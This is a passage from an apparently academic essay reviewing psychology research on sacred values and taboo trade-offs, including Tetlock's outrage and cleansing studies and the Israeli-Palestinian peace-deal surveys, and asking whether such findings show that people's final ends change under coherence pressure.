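Tetlock and colleagues built their sacred value protection model around insults of this kind. Psychologists often picture people as amateur scientists trying to work out causes, or as amateur economists trying to get the most out of their choices. In both pictures, refusing to consider an option is a fault. Tetlock and colleagues add a picture of people as amateur theologians, who are trying to protect sacred values and whose flat refusals can be admirable.

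### Outrage and cleansing

In the model, people respond to a taboo trade-off in two ways. When someone else considers one, they feel *moral outrage*. They judge that person cruel or crazy, feel anger and contempt, and want to punish both the offender and anyone who tolerates the offense. When they have considered one themselves, they feel tainted and turn to *moral cleansing*, acts that reaffirm the value and their loyalty to the community that shares it.

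According to the model, people who consider trading a sacred value for money can feel that they have let their community down, even if they reject the trade within seconds and never feel tempted. This follows from the idea that comparing a sacred value with money already damages it. The model also predicts, for the same reason, that longer consideration does more damage.

Tetlock and colleagues contrast their model with cognitive dissonance theory, the older view that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. Coherence pressure, as the term is used here, is closer to dissonance than to moral cleansing. A woman who imagines selling her vote and immediately rejects the idea has consistent attitudes. The model still predicts that she will want to do something about it, partly to convince herself that she is a good citizen and partly to strengthen the rule against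 selling votes. If that is right, some of what people do after facing a taboo trade-off is not an attempt to become more coherent.

### What different groups would sell

In the early 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 who clearly belonged to one of four camps: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, transplant organs, adoption rights for orphans, and a substitute to serve the buyer's prison sentence.

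On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases, only just above the midpoint, and 2.68 for the routine ones. Responses differed greatly between political groups. Libertarians showed almost no annoyance at the taboo purchases and were angry instead at "moral busy bodies" who invent reasons to stop other people trading. Socialists objected more than anyone else to the routine purchases, and liberals minded paying doctors and lawyers more than conservatives did.

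The students also said how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading the list of taboo purchases and half after. Liberals who had read the list were more willing on average than those who had not (5.68 against 4.35), and so were conservatives (5.46 against 4.48). The order made no clear difference to the socialists, who were keen either way, or to the libertarians, who thought selling adoption rights was a good idea. But only six or seven people from each of these two groups answered in each order, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

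The increase among liberals and conservatives looks like moral cleansing. A simpler possibility is that reading about a market in votes and organs persuaded students that someone was seriously proposing one, which made volunteering to stop it a sensible precaution. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both explanations.

Fiske and Tetlock suggest that a political ideology is, roughly, a preference for applying one of their four models of social life very widely. Libertarians extend pricing to things most people keep out of the market, while Greens extend communal sharing to many non-human beings. This is awkward for Smith's original hope that people would grow more alike as they made their desires more general and unified. An ordinary voter may price some things and refuse to price others by no obvious rule. The libertarian and the Green have both made their values more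 systematic than the voter's, but in different directions.

### A transplant or a million dollars

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages a hospital's resources. In the taboo version, he can pay for a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or keep the $1,000,000 for other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version there is only one liver, and Robert must choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy of six. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly. Others read that he found it very difficult and took a long time. These were the average levels of outrage at what he did:

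| | Quick and easy decision | Slow and difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought less of Robert for hesitating when he had to choose between Johnny and money, but more of him when the choice was between Johnny and another child. Even when he chose to pay for Johnny's transplant, outrage averaged 3.43 if he decided slowly and 1.51 if he decided quickly. Participants who read that he hesitated over the money were also more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation.

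These results fit the idea that comparing a life with money does damage, but participants may have been judging Robert's character. A man who needs a long time to choose a child's life over money might choose the money next time, so it is reasonable to trust him less. The experiment also cannot show whether participants responded to how long the decision took or how difficult it was, because the two always went together. Better equipment might save other children, so whether the choice counts as taboo depends partly on how someone describes it.

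### When people find the conflict in their own decisions

In another experiment in the series, Tetlock and colleagues led some participants to discover a conflict in their own decisions, rather than asking them to judge a fictional manager. They asked 330 people to imagine selling fire insurance in Columbus, Ohio. To make a fair profit, the company could charge $1,000 in the neighbourhoods with the most fires and less elsewhere, or $430 everywhere. After participants had set a price for a home in a high-risk neighbourhood, some of them learned that 70 percent of the people in those neighbourhoods were Black, compared with 10 percent in the safest ones. They could then change the price.

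Of the 52 participants with the most liberal views on race, 27 lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The liberals cut their price by an average of $190, compared with an average of $22 for the other two groups combined. Liberals who had learned about the neighbourhoods also expressed more interest in attending African American cultural events and a rally for racial equality.

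Many of the liberals therefore kept the value and changed the decision that conflicted with it. They were just as interested in the rally when they had first been given a chance to correct the price. For those who did correct it, doing so should have been enough if they had wanted only to remove an inconsistency.

In a related experiment, 199 students judged an insurance executive's pricing. Liberals said that using the risk figures would be wrong even if the figures were accurate. They were no more likely than other students to dispute the figures or to argue that equal prices would earn more in the long run. This counts against the idea that people defending a sacred value will accept any convenient argument.

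### Why a taboo choice can feel easy

In two experiments at the University of Zurich, students found choices between something sacred and something useful slightly easier than routine choices.

The first experiment had 84 students. In one taboo scenario, they imagined running a flooded village that could afford either better flood protection or a facelift for its square. In a tragic scenario, the alternative to flood protection was a training project for unemployed teenagers. The routine scenario was a choice between a job with more pay and one with more holiday. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the difficulty of the taboo choices at 2.34, the routine choice at 2.89 and the tragic choices at 5.25. They felt slightly worse about the taboo choices than the routine one, and much worse about the tragic ones. The order of difficulty was the same in the second experiment, which had 130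 students.

The researchers suggest that a single sacred value may be enough reason to choose an option, so that people do not need to weigh anything. Refusing to compare would then be a quick way out of a conflict. But the students would also have found the taboo choices easy because flood protection in a flooded village is obviously worth more than improving the look of the square. Someone who weighed everything carefully would have decided just as fast. A better test would put something much more valuable on the secular side.

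### Money, peace and apologies

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested offers of up to $100 billion in surveys of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They classed participants as moral absolutists if they said that their people should never give up the disputed land or right, however great the benefit. Moral absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees. The other participants also opposed compromise, but did not rule it out if the benefit was great enough.

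Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. These are examples from the surveys of settlers and refugees, and all of them would create two states:

| | Settlers | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to their homes in Israel |
| With money | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | The United States and the European Union also pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years |
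| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them | Israel also gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The symbolic concessions added no material benefit, because the settlers' basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel and the refugees' basic deal already included a Palestinian state in the West Bank.

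Extra benefits reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. In some versions the extra benefit was a life free of violence, which had the same effect. Peace is an odd example of a secular good, since many people hold human life sacred, but absolutists seem to have seen it as another bribe when it was offered as a reward for giving up land.

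Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger among absolutist students and the odds that absolutist refugees felt "joy" at news of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, they cut the odds of strong support for a violent response by three quarters. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so the concessions seem to have mattered for some reason other than making peace look more likely.

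The researchers assigned the deals at random, but they could not assign people to be absolutists. Absolutists may also have differed from the others in religion or politics, which might explain some of the contrast. The questions about violence also partly concerned what participants expected other members of their group to support. Still, offers from real governments seem to have met a similar response. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) reports that settlers in Gaza became readier to use violence when they considered the compensation Israel was actually offering them to leave. When Atran raised the idea of American aid with Mousa Abu Marzouk, then a deputy leader of Hamas, Abu Marzouk answered angrily, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He did think an Israeli apology for 1948 would be important "as a beginning".

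Even so, Israelis and Palestinians as groups favour some compromises. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* surveyed representative samples of both peoples about 256 possible deals and found 55 that both groups valued above the status quo. Popular deals often combined freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone and the release of prisoners with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Recognizing a Jewish right to Israel was one of the concessions that angered absolutist students. A population can therefore favour a deal on average while some of its members see part of it as a betrayal.

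### A sacred value only a few years old

It is hard to study how Jerusalem became sacred because it has been holy for many centuries. Iran's nuclear programme is a more recent case. Scientific American's *A Taboo Exchange* describes a small first study in which 75 Iranians considered a deal for Iran to give up the programme and the United States to reduce its military aid to Israel. Only eight of them held the programme sacred. Among those eight, adding $40 billion for Iran lowered support for the deal and increased the anger they predicted.

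In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment online with 1,997 Iranians. Of the 1,418 who answered questions about nuclear energy, 14 percent said that Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. These people approved less of a deal when it came with $40 billion or a threat of sanctions than when it came with neither, and they expected it to make Iranians angrier. Neither money nor threats made a difference to the rest of the sample.

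Suspicion does not seem to explain this, because the result held when the researchers accounted for how misleading participants thought each deal was. The effect on approval was weak, though. The researchers found no significant difference between offering money and threatening sanctions, so they combined the two groups.

A further 579 people answered the same questions about nuclear weapons. Thirteen percent held these sacred, but money and threats did not backfire. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the two programmes differ, and point out that many Iranian religious leaders had declared nuclear weapons forbidden. That is plausible, but only 75 people in the sample held the weapons sacred, and a direct comparison of the two experiments found no statistically significant difference in the backfire effect. It does seem clear that people who say they will never trade something can still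 react differently to different offers.

Participants who held the nuclear programme sacred were more religious and more nationalistic than the others. About 15 percent of participants living in Iran held it sacred, compared with 10 percent of those abroad, and within Iran the share was higher in the more rural provinces. The government had been describing the programme as an inalienable right, and one minister had compared the sanctions to those that the Prophet Muhammad and his followers endured. People may have come to hold the programme sacred partly because of such speeches, though government supporters may also have been readier to believe them.

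If the speeches did have this effect, two Iranians with similar values might now differ over nuclear energy because one of them moved abroad. This would be the kind of case Hubin's argument depends on, in which different experiences lead people to different values. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that their values were similar to begin with.

### How long the commitment lasts

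A person who refuses a deal in a questionnaire might accept it later. Some psychologists call sacred values "pseudo-sacred" because people will often trade them when enough is at stake. Atran replies that some people do fight and die for such values. These people, whom he calls devoted actors, hold a value sacred and also feel *fused* with a group, experiencing the group as part of who they are. To measure fusion, researchers ask people to drag a small circle marked "Me" towards a large one that represents the group, and they count a person as fused if the small circle ends up at the very centre.

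The share of devoted actors varies widely. Atran reports that about a fifth of respondents in a representative 2025 survey of Gaza were devoted to rule by Islamic law. In Taiwan in the same year, 49 percent of 613 people likely to respond directly to an invasion, such as reservists and emergency workers, were devoted to democracy. In an earlier Spanish sample, only 12 percent were devoted to democracy, and only after the researchers had reminded participants of terrorist threats.

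In one of Atran's studies, convicted jihadists in 35 Spanish prisons remained fused with their religion and with other Muslims from sentencing to the survey, almost five years later on average. Members of violent gangs grew less attached to both their gangs and the value of honour. This is some evidence that sacred values can outlast the circumstances in which people acquired them, but the comparison probably relied on prisoners' memories of how they felt at sentencing.

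People might refuse because they hold the value or because they fear what others will think, and the difference matters for the argument about coherence. In another study, researchers offered people real money to anonymously write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and then burn it. Some refused, although nobody in their community would have known. Among fighters on the front line in Iraq, the most devoted said they would sooner abandon a group that gave up the value than give up the value themselves. Fear of losing one's place in a group can't easily explain either response.

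Brain scans of supporters of armed jihad showed less activity in areas associated with weighing costs and benefits when the supporters considered sacred values. Most of the samples in this research came from unusual populations, such as jihadists, front-line fighters and people preparing for an invasion. Niazi (2026) warns in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* that researchers chose such samples for their extreme views, so the findings may not apply to people in general. Much of the evidence is also about what people said they would sacrifice, and in several studies the researchers used fusion with a value as a proxy for holding it sacred.

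### Refusal as loyalty

Scientific American describes people's anger at offers of money as "a particularly striking irrationality", and Ginges and colleagues also call the backfire effect irrational. A deal that includes $100 billion does look better than the same deal without it.

But people often prefer to receive less. Tetlock and colleagues mention the guest who offers to pay for dinner at a friend's house instead of returning the invitation. The host would rather have cooked for nothing, and nobody thinks this is a mistake, because payment would turn hospitality into a sale. Similarly, someone who gives up land for peace may see it as a painful sacrifice, but taking cash for the land would make it a sale. If the settlers and refugees cared about this difference, their answers were consistent.

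This defence could excuse almost any apparent inconsistency, since anyone can claim to see a difference between the options. In this case, the symbolic concessions give it some independent support. People softened when the other side also gave up something it could not price, as would be expected if they objected to being bought. If they had merely been stubborn, they would have rejected those deals just as angrily.

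Refusing to set a price may also be part of having certain commitments, as with the parent who will not name a price for a child. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Fiske and Tetlock cite, thinks that comparing a marriage with a rise in salary is impoverishing. A husband is more reliable if he has never worked out what salary would make up for losing his wife. On this reading, the Lakota who say that the Black Hills were never for sale see what $2 billion could buy but refuse to become people who would sell.

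Loyalty can make a refusal coherent without making it right. *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities*, a philosophy paper, describes fanatics as people who define themselves by their devotion to a sacred value. A devoted husband and a refugee who feels joy at a suicide attack may both be loyal in this sense, and their attitudes may be equally coherent. To explain why the refugee's attitude is worse, we have to consider what happens to the victims, which is a matter of substantive rationality.

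If refusing to compare can be coherent, a person can keep a sacred value indefinitely without facing the pressure that was supposed to lead different people to share ends. A defender of convergence can answer that this person has stopped reflecting too early. But if Raz is right, she might lose her loyalty by imagining every possible price, so the exercise is not a neutral way to find out what she values.

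The defender's better answer is that she can examine a value without pricing it. A wife can ask whether her marriage is good for the two people in it without asking what salary would replace it. A settler could ask whether God really promised the land to his people, or what the people already living there are owed. Ideal agents would presumably ask such questions, and their answers might bring them closer together. In the peace-deal experiments, the researchers asked participants to respond to offers but not to reflect on whether the land deserved their loyalty.

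## What changes when people accept the trade

People who refuse every offer in a questionnaire still belong to communities with limited budgets. A town that holds human life sacred does not spend all its money on ambulances, and some members of a people that holds land sacred will vote to accept payment for it. Whether such votes are evidence about final ends depends on what changed in the voters.

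Suppose four members of a tribal council used to oppose any payment for a seized holy site, and all four now vote to accept one:

- Ruth no longer cares about the site for its own sake. She has lost a final end.
- Daniel still cares about it, but less than he cares about building a clinic. He has changed the weight he gives the end.
- Clara has come to see the payment as back rent, which she thinks the tribe may take. She has changed her description of the act.
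- Paul used to think the government would return the site and now thinks it never will. He has changed a belief about the facts.

Clara and Daniel voted the same way, but their later choices might distinguish them. If a mining company offered to buy another holy site, Clara would refuse because that would be a sale. Daniel would ask how many clinics the money would build. Most experiments measure only whether people accept a trade or how much it upsets them, so it takes some work to find out whether people's values changed or only how they saw the trade.

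### Organ markets with safeguards

According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), people outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it when somebody presents it as routine or tragic. The psychologist Adam Waytz gives an example of each in Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. A speaker can make a trade sound routine by talking of "costs and benefits" and "analysis" without mentioning the sacred value or the money. A speaker can also make organ sales sound tragic by calling them the only way to save lives, which sets one sacred value against another.

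Tetlock tried something similar with people who firmly opposed a market in human organs. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, puts opposition at 90 percent of the people surveyed. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues write in *Attending to Moral Values* that Tetlock told the opponents the market would operate only to save people who would otherwise die. The poor would get help to pay for transplants, and the rules would stop people from selling organs because they were desperate for money. After hearing this, 40 percent of those who had held the matter sacred changed their minds.

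Iliev and colleagues treat this as a new way of framing the trade, but the extra information also changed the proposal to a market that protects the poor. Someone who opposed organ sales because they exploit desperate people could accept the revised market without giving up anything she cared about. The 40 percent may have included people like her, along with others who just found the new wording more comfortable. Those who still refused may have objected to something the safeguards did not fix, or doubted that they would work.

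### Roommates and campaign donors

A cleaner test would keep the exchange the same and change only the relationship that people see in it. *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges* (McGraw and Tetlock, 2005) attempted this in four experiments based on Fiske's models of social life. One involved an offer from a roommate. According to *The Price of Friendship*, Johar's commentary on the experiments, an openly commercial offer confused participants more than an offer to return like for like or one that disguised the payment. But they were as willing to accept the commercial offer as the like-for-like one, and more willing to accept the disguised payment than either.

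Another experiment concerned the Clinton administration's practice of letting major campaign donors spend a night in the Lincoln Bedroom of the White House. Justifying this as friends returning a favour to friends reduced the outrage of some participants, but not of those who already disliked Clinton. Johar points out that these critics might have ignored the justification, disbelieved it or found it insufficient. Which of these happened matters for whether the critics and Clinton's supporters share ends. Someone who agrees that friends may return favours, but doubts that the donors were friends, shares the supporters' view of friendship and disagrees with them about a fact.

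Johar also distrusts written scenarios because they draw attention to a social rule and leave out most of the other things that would matter in real life. Participants may then answer as they think they should. Many said that a man in one scenario should not sell a pen at any price when the offer crossed the boundaries of a relationship, yet people often sell objects of sentimental value on eBay.

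### Masses said in India

McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) based some of the experiments in *From the Commercial to the Communal* on a real practice. Catholics can ask a priest to dedicate a Mass to someone who is ill or has died, and they customarily donate about $20. American churches with too few priests had been sending some of these requests to priests in India and sharing the donations with them.

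The researchers told 101 students about the practice. One group also read that everyone is part of God's community and that God does not mind who says the Mass. Another read that the Church was matching supply with demand, and a third read no justification. On a seven-point scale, distress averaged 2.81 with the communal justification, 3.78 with the commercial one and 4.00 with none. The communal justification seems to have reduced distress, while the commercial one made no clear difference.

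Two later experiments examined when such justifications work. In one, 193 students read about the Masses while remembering an eight-digit number, which was either the same digit repeated or a harder string of different digits. In the other, 158 people read about a drug company that had lost $50 million on a new drug and planned to raise the price of a popular one. The company said it needed the money either for research that would benefit everyone or for profits that would benefit investors. Beforehand, some participants had planned how to persuade a busy friend to help them, which was supposed to make them alert to persuasion. The others had planned how to avoid disturbing a friend. These were the average levels of distress:

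| | Communal justification | Commercial justification |
|---|---|---|
| Masses, easy number | 3.08 | 3.69 |
| Masses, hard number | 2.63 | 4.13 |
| Drug price, planned not to disturb a friend | 4.97 | 5.86 |
| Drug price, planned to persuade a friend | 5.29 | 5.21 |

The communal justification had a larger advantage when people had less attention to spare, and none when they were thinking about persuasion. We would expect this if the justification worked by keeping people from noticing the conflict. But both effects only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Thinking about a company's motives is also different from thinking about what medicine is for, so people who became suspicious were not necessarily reasoning better about their values.

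The justification for the Masses can also hold up on reflection, because a Catholic might think about what a Mass is and conclude that it does not matter who says it. In a pilot study of 106 people, the communal justification reassured those who attended services at least occasionally more than those who rarely or never attended. McGraw and colleagues suspect that people who care about a church are more willing to believe its excuses. Churchgoers may also understand better what a Mass is supposed to achieve.

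The communal justification made no difference where people already accepted commerce. Average distress over a software company's price rise was 4.53 with either justification, and for a wrinkle drug it was about 3 with either. But for a cholesterol drug, it fell from 4.53 to 3.47 when the company appealed to the common good.

### Methods for negotiators

In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) draw on experiments and history to suggest how negotiators can reach an agreement that neither side will regard as a betrayal. They recommend sincere apologies and symbolic concessions, like those that softened absolutists in the peace-deal surveys. They also suggest refining a sacred value to exclude outdated claims, using its ambiguity, shifting the context, ranking values provisionally, and reframing who is responsible for what.

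These methods change different things. Two sides who both hold Jerusalem sacred could sign the same document because the name is vague, while still disagreeing about the holy city's boundaries. Neither would have changed its ends, and the conflict might return when somebody drew a map. Refining a value goes further. Members of a religious movement who decide that their duty to a holy place is to keep it open for prayer, not to govern it, have a new understanding of what they want.

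Abraham Lincoln's 1862 letter to the newspaper editor Horace Greeley is a famous example of provisional ranking. Lincoln wrote that his paramount object in the war was to save the Union, and that he would free all, some or none of the slaves if that would save it. He added that he still wished all people everywhere could be free. He put the Union ahead of emancipation for the time being, and doing so did not require him to stop caring about either.

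### Facts that fit the verdict

A person can also escape a trade-off by deciding that her values don't conflict. Someone who thinks the death penalty is wrong but deters murder faces a hard choice, which disappears if she decides that it doesn't deter anyone. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) studied this using versions of the trolley problem and real controversies. The more immoral an act seemed to participants, apart from its consequences, the less benefit and the more harm they expected from it.

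The correlation could mean that people condemn an act because they think it will not work. To test this, Liu and Ditto gave participants essays arguing that capital punishment was right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about costs or benefits, but participants' beliefs about them shifted to match the moral argument they had read. A person who comes to accept an act on principle may therefore also come to think it more effective.

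In the real controversies, moral and factual beliefs matched most closely among people with strong moral convictions and those who considered themselves well informed. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* notes that much of the political and media elite fits this description. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use "factualization" to mean building factual-sounding justifications for moral judgements. They think people's social groups then reinforce these justifications.

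This is coherence pressure, but it distorts people's beliefs without changing their final ends. It can also increase disagreement. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that groups with different moral values come to hold different factual beliefs too. However, people do not always adjust their factual beliefs to fit their values. The liberals who objected to the insurance executive's prices were no more likely than other students to dispute the risk figures.

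### Absolute values and small risks

If a value has a finite weight, some benefit is large enough to justify sacrificing it. Write *b* for the benefit of an act, *p* for the probability that it does harm, *n* for the number of harms, and *w* for how bad each one is. Someone who weighs them in the standard way accepts the act when

b > p · n · w

If *w* is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite whenever there is any chance of harm, so no finite benefit is enough. A person who really gives old-growth forests infinite weight should refuse a one-in-ten-million chance of losing an acre as firmly as she would refuse to clear a whole forest.

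Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people do not behave this way. They asked 49 people to imagine approving or rejecting genetically engineered wheat. Some participants said of a particular harm that they would accept the wheat only if it caused none, or would not accept it even then. In those cases, they still approved it 43 percent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5 percent of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten.

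Because people might round a tiny probability down to zero, Baron and Leshner also varied the number of harms, such as how many dolphins would die in fishing nets or how many children would work in a factory. Participants with absolute values were more willing to accept small numbers than large ones, just as other people were. Their values seem to have had finite weight all along. If so, participants stopped describing their values as absolute, but the weight of those values didn't change.

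Baron and Leshner compare such absolute statements to the claim that all apples are red, which people may accept until they think of a green one. In an interview study, 50 students considered 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or exposing steelworkers to dangerous chemicals. They called 57 percent of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked for a benefit that would justify the act, the students thought of one about half the time but withdrew only about 10 percent of their absolute answers.

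A written experiment with 63 people produced a larger effect. Some participants had to imagine benefits that would justify the trade, but only for half of the issues. On those issues, the share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 percent, while on the others it rose from 46 to 47 percent. Baron and Leshner's description of absolute values as "strong opinions, weakly held" seems too dismissive, because people kept 34 of the 51 absolute answers that the researchers challenged. For 16 of those 34, they had just written down an exception themselves.

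Of the 17 absolute answers that people gave up, nine had an exception for trading like for like, such as losing some species to save more. Someone who makes this exception may still value species just as much relative to money. She may have decided that protecting species means saving as many as possible rather than never harming any. Only six of the answers involved giving up the value for a different good, which would be a clearer sign that the value has limited weight. However, the researchers had earlier asked everyone about like-for-like trades, which may have suggested that answer.

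When two absolute values conflicted, 32 people usually resolved it much as they would any other conflict, by favouring one value or cutting back on both. But in 23 percent of these cases, they said that such a choice could always be avoided, compared with 12 percent of conflicts between ordinary values. This looks like a milder form of what Liu and Ditto found, in which people keep both values by doubting that they will have to choose.

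### Sacred while it is cheap

Baron and Leshner made the sacred side of the trade smaller, whereas Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values*, consider a larger secular side. They observe that most research on sacred values has involved low stakes, and argue that people's deference to these values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can fund every sacred cause without limit. Governments then have to rely on shadow prices, prices that their decisions imply but nobody needs to announce.

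Suppose a government pays $5 million for a road barrier expected to save one life, but refuses to pay $50 million for another barrier that would also save one. Its decisions imply a price for a life between those sums, even if every minister says that life is priceless.

This argument rests on scarcity, which seems hard for any community to escape. But it does not show what the ministers want. If they spent the $50 million on hospitals, they may have been trading lives for other lives. The absolutists' anger in the peace-deal surveys also suggests that higher stakes do not make everyone give way. An explicit offer may look like a bribe where a line in a budget does not. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic themselves suggest that absolute moral commitments may be essential to social cohesion.

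### Values that are good for business

Companies often present sacred values as good for profits. In *Instrumental use erodes sacred values*, a blog post about the research, Ruttan (2021) mentions the "business case" for sustainability and diversity, and adds that many charities make a similar economic case for their causes. An employer might say it values diversity because a diverse staff is more creative. Nobody has to give up the value, since the company claims to be advancing it.

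In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) ran seven studies with 2,785 participants to test how people respond to seeing someone use a sacred value for self-interested purposes. In six studies, they afterwards considered the value less sacred. In two studies they were also less willing to donate to related causes, and in the seventh they were less resistant to trading the value away.

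One might expect the opposite from the sacred value protection model. Ruttan and Nordgren attribute the difference partly to a lack of outrage. An open offer to sell a sacred value prompts people to defend it, but a company that praises the value while profiting from it causes less alarm. They also found evidence that when people see a value used this way, it changes how they think others normally treat it.

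In an interview in Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money*, Ruttan said that a value that enters the world of profit is no longer regarded as "an end in itself". Of all these studies, hers come closest to showing that people gave up a final end. But people may rate the environment as less sacred because they give it less weight, while still wanting to protect it for its own sake. They may also donate less because they have grown cynical about anyone who asks for money in its name. To show that they had stopped valuing the environment for its own sake, researchers would have to test whether they still cared about it when protecting it brought no profit or other advantage.

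Even if some participants did lose a final end, they probably weren't resolving a conflict among their attitudes. They saw other people treat a value a certain way and began to do the same, which looks more like imitation than coherence pressure. Such a loss would be good evidence that people's ends can shift for poor reasons, but weaker evidence that the demand for coherence shifts them.

### Evasion or a better understanding of the end

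Reframing could be a way of evading a conflict. The person would still want what she wanted before, but the new description would keep her from noticing that she is acting against it. If so, the communal justification for a drug's price works like a euphemism, and we should expect people to return to their old judgement once somebody describes the act plainly.

Specificationists, who think that practical reasoning can make an overly abstract end more specific, would give a more favourable account. The end of honouring the Black Hills leaves open whether the Lakota may accept rent for the time the government has held them. Someone who concludes that accepting rent is permissible but a sale would still be wrong has made her end more specific. People who accepted an organ market once it protected the poor may have done something similar.

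The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Against extensionality* (2022) that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under different descriptions. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon can see the act as murdering his daughter or as obeying a goddess, and Bermúdez thinks he can rationally respond to both descriptions while knowing that they refer to the same act.

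This seems to explain why Agamemnon is torn. It is less helpful as a defence of what he does, because he could make the killing easier for himself by thinking only about obedience. A change of description is more likely to be honest if the person can keep the old description in mind and still stand by her decision. Clara should be able to say that some people call the payment a sale, and explain why she thinks they are wrong.

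The argument from human psychology needs cases in which people resolve a conflict by adopting a different end that their reasons did not favour, and neither reading quite supplies them. If people are evading a conflict, their final ends have not changed. If they are working out what an end requires, the end may have become more definite, but they had reasons for the change. Some reframing might qualify, for instance if a person could make her old end more definite in several equally good ways and settled on whichever one a negotiator happened to suggest. To identify such cases, researchers would first have to rule out evasion.

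### Testing the new judgement on fresh cases

One way to separate the possibilities is to see whether a new judgement carries over to cases that the original justification did not mention. Suppose a man who used to oppose organ markets now accepts one because it saves lives and protects the poor. A few days later, researchers could ask him about three further proposals, with these predictions:

| What changed | Payment for bone marrow, with the same safeguards but in blunt language | An organ market without safeguards, in reassuring language | An organ market that saves no extra lives but earns a fortune |
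|---|---|---|---|
| Only his description of the act | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| His understanding of the end | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The weight he gives the end | Accepts | May accept | May accept |

The middle proposal is especially useful because a person who has worked out what an end requires should have new grounds for refusing some trades as well as for accepting others. Someone who accepts any trade described in the right words has probably learned nothing about his end. Another useful check would be to tell him that the original market would not really save lives. If he had changed a belief about the facts rather than his understanding of the end, this correction should reverse his decision.

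Baron and Leshner's written experiment is the closest to such a test. The change did not carry over to issues that participants had not reconsidered. That does not necessarily mean the change was shallow, because those issues involved different values, and thinking about what protecting forests requires does not teach someone about child labour.

For each issue, participants also said how much harm they would cause to prevent a greater harm of the same kind, for example by giving up one forest to save a bigger one. After they looked for exceptions, the amount they would accept rose by 2.5 percentage points of the harm prevented. On issues they had not reconsidered, it fell by 2.2 points. This is some evidence that a new judgement can carry over within a single value, though the effect is small and participants had already seen the same questions.

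Better tests would need new cases and a longer delay. The change that Horne, Powell and Hummel produced with a single counterexample lasted at least several hours, but a change in final ends should last much longer. The tests would also need a comparison group that reads equally striking but irrelevant cases, because Iliev and colleagues found that people sometimes judge a dilemma by contrast with the ones they have just read. A shift on a new case might therefore have nothing to do with what people value.

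## Whether the route decides the outcome

Suppose Ruth, the council member who no longer cares about the holy site for its own sake, really has lost a final end. She might have lost it however the council conducted its debate, or she might have kept it if the council had discussed the site before the clinic. Her ends would depend on her route only in the second case. A direct test would compare otherwise similar people whose routes differed only by an accident of order or choice, and check whether any difference in their ends lasts.

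Psychologists have run many experiments that meet some of these conditions. Most used job offers, posters or household goods, and very few involved anything sacred.

### How one feature of a job changes the others

In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to rate possible features of a job. The students then imagined receiving offers from two chains of department stores. Splendor offered a short commute and a private office, but low pay and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered better pay and more holiday, but a long commute and a cubicle. For half of the students, Splendor was in a fun part of town with good shops and restaurants, and Bonnie's Best was in a dull industrial area. For the other half, the researchers swapped the locations.

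Location decided most of the choices. Splendor attracted 92 percent of the students when it had a better location than Bonnie's Best and 28 percent when it had a worse one. That is reasonable, since people spend a lot of time near their work. But when the students rated the other features again, they generally rated those of the job they had chosen higher than before and those of the job they had rejected lower. Being near a good restaurant doesn't make a private office more useful, so the students had apparently adjusted their view of offices to fit a decision they had made for another reason, which psychologists call a coherence shift.

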